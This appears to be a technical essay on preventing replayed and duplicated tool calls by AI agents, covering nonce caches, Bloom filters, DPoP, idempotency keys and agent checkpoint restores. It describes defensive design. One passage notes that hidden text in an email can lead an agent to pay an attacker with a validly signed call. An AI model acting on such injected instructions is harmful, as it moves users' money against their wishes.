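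When its nonce cache is full, a gateway could use a moving cutoff, as IPsec does. Before deleting the nonce with the oldest timestamp, the gateway would start refusing every message with that timestamp or an earlier one. It would then never accept a replay of a call whose nonce it had deleted. During a flood the replay window would shrink, perhaps to ten seconds, and only delayed calls would fail. The gateway should keep a separate cutoff for each agent, so that one agent's flood can't shrink the window for the others.

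TLS 1.3 has a similar problem with early data, which a returning client sends in its first message, before the server has contributed anything new. The 2018 standard, RFC 8446, lets the server delete each returning client's ticket after one use or remember recent opening messages. Remembering all of them would take ever more memory, so the server records only those within a time window and rejects early data from outside it. IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* replaced that standard in July 2026 and describes itself as a minor update.

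A TLS server can refuse early data with little disruption, because the handshake can continue as an ordinary connection over which the client resends the data. Halfrost's *TLS 1.3 0-RTT and Anti-Replay* notes that a server handles an unknown ticket this way. A server can therefore refuse early data whenever its cache is full, but a gateway that refuses a tool call may interrupt an agent's task.

DPoP is the closest of these designs to a signed tool call. It protects the access tokens that programs use with web services. With each request, the client signs a proof that contains a unique identifier, the creation time, the HTTP method and the web address. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* lets the server remember each identifier for as long as it would accept the proof. To save memory, the server should refuse unnecessarily long identifiers or store only a hash.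 Attesto, a library that implements DPoP, records the identifier only after every other check has passed.

DPoP can also handle unreliable clocks by having the server issue a value that contains its own time, which the client includes in its proofs. The server then measures each proof's age by its own clock alone. This also stops someone with temporary access to a client from preparing signed proofs dated weeks ahead. The IETF's example is a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine.

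A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request. An MCP server normally receives all its tool calls at one web address and by one HTTP method, so a proof made for `read_file` would also be valid for a call to `delete_file`. An attacker at a proxy who intercepted a proof before its first use could attach it to a different call. A signature that covers the payload, as in Microsoft's design, prevents this.

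### Using a Bloom filter to save memory

A Bloom filter can record nonces without storing them. It is a row of *m* bits, all 0 at first. To add a nonce, the gateway applies *k* hash functions to it, each of which picks one position, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a nonce, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the nonce is new. If all are 1, the gateway has probably seen the nonce before, though other nonces may together have set all of those bits.

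After *n* nonces, the chance that a new one looks like a repeat is about

*p* ≈ (1 − *e*<sup>−*kn*/*m*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 10,000 nonces, 100,000 bits and seven hash functions, *kn*/*m* is 0.7 and the false-positive rate *p* is about 0.8%. The filter takes 12.5 KB, about a hundredth of the memory needed to store the nonces themselves. At 33 messages a second, the gateway would wrongly refuse about one call every four seconds. With 300,000 bits and 21 hash functions, the false-positive rate falls to about one in 1.8 million, or one wrong refusal every 15 hours, and the filter still takes under 40 KB.

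The filter can wrongly refuse a new call, but it won't accept a replay of a recorded one, because it keeps every nonce it records. After a wrong refusal, the sender can sign the call again with a new nonce.

The gateway can't remove a single nonce from a filter, because clearing that nonce's bits might erase part of another. Instead, it can use two filters and check both for every call. It adds new nonces to one filter for a full retention period, then empties the other and starts filling that one. Each nonce stays for one to two retention periods, and the error rate roughly doubles when both filters are full.

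A flood has the same effect on a Bloom filter as on a cache that refuses new calls when full. If 50,000 nonces go into the 100,000-bit filter, it wrongly refuses about 81% of new calls. At the traffic levels in Microsoft's defaults, an ordinary cache seems better, because saving a megabyte doesn't justify even rare wrong refusals. A service with a million calls a second and a five-minute window would have to remember 300 million nonces, which would take about 36 GB in an ordinary cache but 375 MB in a filter with ten bits per nonce.

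### A nonce registry for agent payments

In February 2026, Lan and colleagues at eBay tested a nonce cache on the signed approvals that let agents pay for things. Their verifier stands between the agents and the payment service. It first checks the approval's signature and age. To check that the approval matches the context of the request, it then hashes details of the request, such as the task, the agent and the merchant, and compares the result with the hash in the approval. Finally, it records the nonce with a "set if absent" operation and refuses the payment if the nonce was already there.

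The researchers wrote the verifier in Python and sent it simulated traffic with many requests at once. They compared four versions:

| Checks besides signature and age | Same approval used again | Approval used for another task or shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | Missed |
| Nonce only | Stopped | Missed |
| Context only | Missed | Stopped |
| Nonce and context | Stopped | Stopped |

The full version stopped every attack and refused no legitimate requests. The verifier's rules are exact and the researchers simulated the attacks that the rules cover, so this result is weak evidence of how it would do against new kinds of attack. The comparison with the partial versions is more useful because it confirms that the verifier needs both checks.

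At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. A separate breakdown totals 3.7 milliseconds: 2.5 for the signature, 1.0 for the nonce registry and 0.2 for the context check. At 100 requests a second, the three figures are exactly 2.500, 1.000 and 0.200, which suggests the simulation used preset delays. A company should measure its own system before relying on these times.

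The memory figures need similar care. The researchers tried windows from 5 to 300 seconds and found that the registry never took more than about 12 MB, from which they conclude that its size depends on peak concurrency, not on the total number of past payments. But each test lasted only ten seconds, so the registry could never contain more than about 100,000 nonces. Under sustained traffic, its size depends on the arrival rate and the window. At 10,000 payments a second and 120 bytes per nonce, it would need:

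| Window | Nonces | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50,000 | 6 MB |
| 60 seconds | 600,000 | 72 MB |
| 300 seconds | 3 million | 360 MB |
| 1 day | 864 million | 104 GB |

Lan and colleagues propose a 60-second window and estimate that the cache would need several megabytes of memory. By this calculation it would need about ten times that much, which a gateway could still easily hold.

A 60-second window may be too short. The algorithm counts from the approval's timestamp, so if the timestamp records when the user signed, the agent has a minute to spend the money. Someone who asks an agent to buy concert tickets when they go on sale tomorrow needs an approval that lasts a day, and the verifier would then have to keep used nonces for a day too. It makes more sense to store nonces for that long in a database on disk, alongside the permanent transaction record that a payment service has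 to maintain anyway.

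## Which repeated calls does the cache miss or wrongly refuse?

A nonce cache can detect a replay only if the gateway still has the nonce and the repeated message carries the same one. A restart can erase the nonce, a second gateway may never have received it, and a legitimate retry may carry a new one. A cache that compares the contents of calls can wrongly refuse a new call, because two separate actions can have identical contents.

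### Restarting with an empty cache

A gateway that keeps its nonces in memory loses them when it restarts. Suppose an agent's signed payment runs at 10:00, the gateway restarts at 10:01, and an attacker sends a copy at 10:02. The signature is valid, the message is two minutes old and the cache is empty, so the gateway lets the payment through again. An attacker who can crash the gateway, perhaps with oversized arguments, doesn't have to wait for a routine restart.

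*OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), which describes a network where agents register and find services, requires replay protection to last as long as a request is valid, even across a restart. A gateway can meet this requirement by saving each nonce to disk before it forwards the call.

After a restart, the gateway can also do without the old nonces by refusing old messages. If it starts at time *S* and accepts timestamps up to *A* ahead of its own clock, every message it accepted before the restart is dated *S* + *A* or earlier. It can therefore block replays of those messages by refusing everything dated *S* + *A* or earlier. If *A* is one minute, agents with correct clocks can't make calls for about a minute. With a five-minute window, waiting for all the old messages to expire would take six minutes.

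### Sharing a record between gateways

A company may run several copies of its gateway, each with its own memory. If a load balancer spreads messages at random over *n* copies, a replay reaches a gateway that has no record of the nonce with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 90% for ten copies. An attacker who resends the message often enough could make one payment run ten times. *APEX* (2026), a design for payments by agents, has a similar limit: it only partly prevents double settlement, and only on a single node.

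The load balancer could instead use the nonce to choose the gateway, so exact copies go to the same one. This works until the company adds or removes a gateway, which changes the assignments. A shared store avoids that problem but adds at least one network round trip to every call.

The delay depends largely on whether the store writes to disk before it answers. *No Decision Without a Record* tested both approaches for an audit record in PostgreSQL. With the database's normal setting, which writes to disk before confirming, crashes lost no confirmed records in five runs. With a faster setting, which confirms first and writes shortly afterwards, crashes lost seven confirmed records over five runs. In a nonce store, each lost record would let an attacker replay a call.

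Writing the audit record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision at low load. One customer's record could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. A nonce store should do better because it can save nonces in any order, whereas the audit design chains each customer's records and must add them one at a time. The tests also ran on a single laptop. The paper cites a prototype by Beshane that handled about 27,000 requests a second when it buffered its records, but only about 242, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds, when it saved each one to disk. That delay hardly matters to an agent that takes seconds to choose an action, but the lower throughput could matter to a large company.

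If the gateway can't reach the store, it has to refuse calls or run them without a replay check. The service in *No Decision Without a Record* lets the operator choose for each role. It refuses the call if the role is set to "closed". Otherwise, it runs the call and leaves a marker in a local log. In 17,810 calls during crashes of the database, the cache or the service itself, no call under a role set to "closed" ran without recorded permission. The default is to run the call, so a role gets this protection only if the operator sets it to "closed".

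When the replay store can't be reached, it seems best to refuse calls that move money or change data, and to run harmless reads and note them in the log. Lan and colleagues refuse a payment whenever any check fails, so an attacker who can cut off the store can stop every payment.

A store can also fail after saving a nonce but before confirming the save. The gateway then refuses the call without running it, and if the agent sends the same message again, the gateway refuses it as a replay. The agent can recover by signing the call again with a new nonce. The audit tests produced a similar mismatch. Of 155,946 requests, 287 left a record although the client never received an answer.

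### New identifiers for the same action

The cache also misses an honest retry if the client signs the call again. When a client loses a response and reissues the call under a new `id`, as MCP now requires, its software normally adds a new nonce too. The gateway correctly accepts the message because it is not a copy, but if the original payment went through, the supplier gets paid twice.

The cache doesn't protect against a misled agent either. If hidden text in an email leads an agent to pay an attacker, the agent's software signs the call with the correct key, the current time and a new nonce, so the call passes every check. A second payment an hour later would pass for the same reason.

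### Comparing contents instead of identifiers

To catch retries, a gateway could compute a hash of the agent's name, the tool and the arguments, and refuse any call that matches one from the last five minutes. Here is how it would treat five pairs of calls:

| Two calls within five minutes | Same hash? | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer of 200, and a retry after a lost response | Yes | Refused, correctly |
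| Two requests for the status of job 42 | Yes | Refused, wrongly |
| Payments of 200 for two equal invoices from one supplier | Yes | Refused, wrongly |
| A deletion, sent again with the user's confirmation | Yes | Refused, wrongly |
| One payment with the note "March rent", then "Rent for March" | No | Runs, wrongly |

An agent that has started a long job may have to poll it, asking for its status every few seconds until the job finishes. Returning the earlier answer instead of refusing the repeated call wouldn't help, because the agent would keep reading "still running" after the job had ended. Status requests are easy to exempt because they don't change anything.

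Under MCP, when a user confirms a deletion, the client sends the original call again with the user's answer attached outside the arguments. A gateway that hashes only the arguments would block the second call as a repeat, so every confirmed deletion would fail. Including the answer in the hash would prevent this.

The calls to pay the two invoices don't contain enough information for the gateway to tell them apart. If the payment tool also took an invoice number, the two payments would have different hashes, and a retry of either would still match the original. Comparing calls by their contents is reliable only to the extent that the contents identify the action the user wanted.

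### Returning the first result

An idempotency key identifies the action directly, because it stays the same when the client retries with a new `id` and nonce. The tool server stores the key with the result of the first call, and returns that result if the key arrives again. For the earlier transfer from an account holding 1,000, it works like this:

| Call | Key | What the tool server does | Balance |
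|---|---|---|---|
| `id` 7 | `rent-march` | Transfers 200 and stores the result, but the response gets lost | 800 |
| `id` 8 | `rent-march` | Finds the key and returns the stored result | 800 |

The client receives the confirmation it missed, and no second transfer takes place.

The server has to save the key and make the transfer together, or a crash between the two steps could leave one without the other. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that puts both in one database transaction, so both take effect or neither does. If a second call with the same key arrives while the first is still running, it waits. It gets the stored receipt if the first call succeeds, but if the first call fails, the database drops that call's entry and the second may run. The server also keeps a hash of each request, so it can refuse a call that reuses a key with a different amount.

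A database transaction can't include a payment at an outside bank, so the tool server has to pass the key on to the bank, and the bank has to support keys too.

Li proves that checking before a retry can't always prevent duplicates. Li also proves that keys can prevent them if the service executes the action for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes interrupted batches where they stopped. A client can then keep resending the request with the same key until it gets a response, and the action happens exactly once even if the first request is still in progress.

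In Li's simulations, letting every write accept a key reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further help. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. When software around the model attached the keys, 99% of runs performed every action exactly once. Having the agent framework supply the key is therefore better than relying on the model to do so. For x402 payments, Li and colleagues likewise found that repeated submissions no longer obtained extra service once the server stored each payment's identifier.

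### Computing the key from the call

A framework can generate a random key, save it before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. Two designs instead compute the key from the call itself. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes one used in a commercial system for managing work orders. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes the other, which runs in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools.

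| | Pan and Hou | Mansoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The key comes from | Input fields that the developer selects for each tool | The agent, the action, all the arguments and a time bucket |
| It matches for | 24 hours by default | The rest of the time bucket, whose length the paper doesn't give |

Both designs compare contents, but Pan and Hou's lets the developer decide which contents to compare. A payment tool's key could include the invoice number and leave out the note, so two calls for the same invoice with the notes "March rent" and "Rent for March" would have the same key.

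A poor choice of fields for the cache key can cause an error that nobody notices, whereas a refusal would at least alert someone. Suppose a maintenance tool's key uses only the shop and the type of problem. If two machines in one shop have the same type of problem on the same day, the second request returns the first machine's ticket, and the agent reports that it has created a ticket for the second machine.

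Mansoor and colleagues' time bucket is a fixed period, and every call within it gets the same time value. With ten-minute buckets, a retry can get a different key from the original call:

| Call | Time | Bucket | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 10:09:58 | 10:00 to 10:10 | A |
| Retry | 10:10:03 | 10:10 to 10:20 | B |

The two calls are five seconds apart, but the server treats them as separate payments. Payments at 10:00:05 and 10:09:50 for two equal invoices share a key if their arguments are the same, so the supplier gets only one payment.

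If a call is equally likely to come at any point in a bucket of length *B*, a retry after a shorter delay *d* falls into the next bucket with probability *d*/*B*. For a retry after 30 seconds:

| Bucket length | Chance that the key changes |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 24 hours | 0.03% |

Longer buckets miss fewer retries but suppress more legitimate repeats. Pan and Hou's window presumably starts when the first call arrives, so a retry soon afterwards can't fall outside it.

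Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm avoids the boundary during its own retries because it receives the key once and uses it for every attempt. The problem can still arise if the wrapper gives up and the model calls the tool again, or if a restart makes the software recompute the key. Saving the original key would prevent the problem after a restart. It would also prevent it when the model calls the tool again, if the framework recognised the new call as a retry.

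### What the two experiments measured

Pan and Hou gave the model MiniMax-M2.7 the same 50 tasks with ordinary tools and with their redesigned ones. It completed 64% of the tasks with the ordinary tools and 88% with the redesigned ones, while the average delay rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds. But the new tools also looked up names, previewed actions and suggested next steps, and the researchers didn't count duplicates or test the key separately. Errors from invented or incorrect identifiers fell by 12, which equals the number of extra tasks completed, so better lookup probably explains most of the gain.

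Mansoor and colleagues counted duplicates in 300 runs of a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The simulated environment produced timeouts, delayed updates and half-finished actions. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The wrapper checks whether an action has taken effect before it retries, and attaches a key to each attempt.

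| Share of runs with duplicates | Customer task, without and with wrapper | Invoice task, without and with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Few faults | 20%, 0% | 32%, 0% |
| Moderate faults | 44%, 16% | 52%, 16% |
| Many faults | 72%, 20% | 76%, 20% |

The researchers had told the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit. Each percentage also comes from only 25 runs. The paper reports a significant reduction in duplicates in all six settings, but by its own figures two of them narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

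A smaller test compared parts of the wrapper. Retrying without a check led to duplicates in about 42% of runs, checking without ever retrying in 20%, and the full wrapper in 28%. A retry with the same key couldn't have caused a duplicate if the simulated services had honoured the keys, so perhaps they ignored them or the model started new calls with new keys. The experiment is good evidence for checking before a retry but provides little evidence about keys, for which Li's results are much stronger.

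### Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

Many agent frameworks can save an agent's state as a checkpoint and restore it after a crash, but restoring the agent doesn't undo what it did elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid. It transfers $500 again under a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a separate payment.

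A conventional program can be written to reuse the same reference when it repeats a request, but a language model writes the request afresh and may change the reference. Small rounding differences in the hardware can alter its output even at the setting meant to make it most predictable. If the cache key is computed from all the arguments, a new reference changes the key and the cache misses the repeat. Pan and Hou's method could still catch it if the developer had left the reference out of the selected fields.

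Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten runs in one setup can't show how often this happens in practice, but the researchers also found reports of repeated or stale actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

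A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In the tests, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. The list works here because the restored agent presents the old approval unchanged, whereas it gives the payment a new reference. *Safe to Resume?*, a 2026 paper on restoring agents, warns more generally that repeated steps can turn out differently after a restore while earlier approvals remain usable. It found no general mechanism that prevents this.

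As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a layer that logs every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log:

| New call after a restore | What ACRFence would do |
|---|---|
| Same intent, such as the same amount and recipient under a new reference | Return the recorded result without running the call |
| Different intent, such as another recipient | Block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task |
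| Reuse of a spent approval | Warn the agent before the call goes out |

The researchers haven't built ACRFence yet, and they acknowledge that its model could misjudge calls. Like a hash, it could fail to distinguish two equal invoices. But ACRFence would run only after a restore, so it wouldn't interfere with ordinary work.

A more dependable approach is to give each debt an identifier before the agent acts. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent tries to pay a hotel deposit twice and gives the second payment a new key. The system still refuses the second payment or refers it for review, because it records which deposit each payment settles and this deposit already has a payment. This works well for invoices and bookings, but a gift to a friend has no such identifier unless the software creates one when the user requests the gift.

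### Keeping the two records separate

Nonces and idempotency keys both recognise repeats, so a developer might be tempted to use one value for both. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet*, keeps them apart in a November description of the same network as the *Yellow Paper*. When a sender retries a request there, the fields change as follows:

| Field | Purpose | On a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Connects log entries about one request | Stays the same |
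| Idempotency key | Prevents a second execution | Stays the same |
| Nonce | Exposes a copied message | Usually changes |
| Timestamp | Limits how long the message is valid | Changes when the sender signs again |

If the receiver used one value both to detect replays and to recognize retries, refusing a repeated message would leave an honest client without its result. Returning the stored result would give it, and any account details in it, to anyone with a copy of the message. With separate values, an honest client can sign a retry that contains a new nonce and the original idempotency key, which an attacker without the signing key can't do.

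The two records also need different lifetimes. A nonce can expire along with its message, often after a few minutes, but a key has to last as long as anyone might retry. For a payment with a five-minute replay window and a key that lasts 24 hours, the combinations work out like this:

| Second message | Nonce and age check only | Key only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy after two minutes | Refused | Returns the first result | Refused |
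| Exact copy after two days | Refused | Pays again | Refused |
| Retry after a minute with a new nonce and the same key | Pays again | Returns the first result | Returns the first result |
| Restored agent with a new nonce and a new key | Pays again | Pays again | Pays again |

OpenAgenet also separates the two checks when someone registers a service in its directory. The nonce check handles copied messages. To find duplicate registrations, the directory compares the service's permanent identifier, its version and hashes of its contents. If all match an earlier registration, it treats the request as a retry. If the version is the same but the contents differ, it reports a conflict. After a timeout, the sender should look up the result or retry with the same material, and must not create a new identifier.

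The nonce check belongs at the gateway, which can reject a copied message before it reaches any tool. The tool server should handle the idempotency key, because only the component that makes the payment can save the key in the same step.
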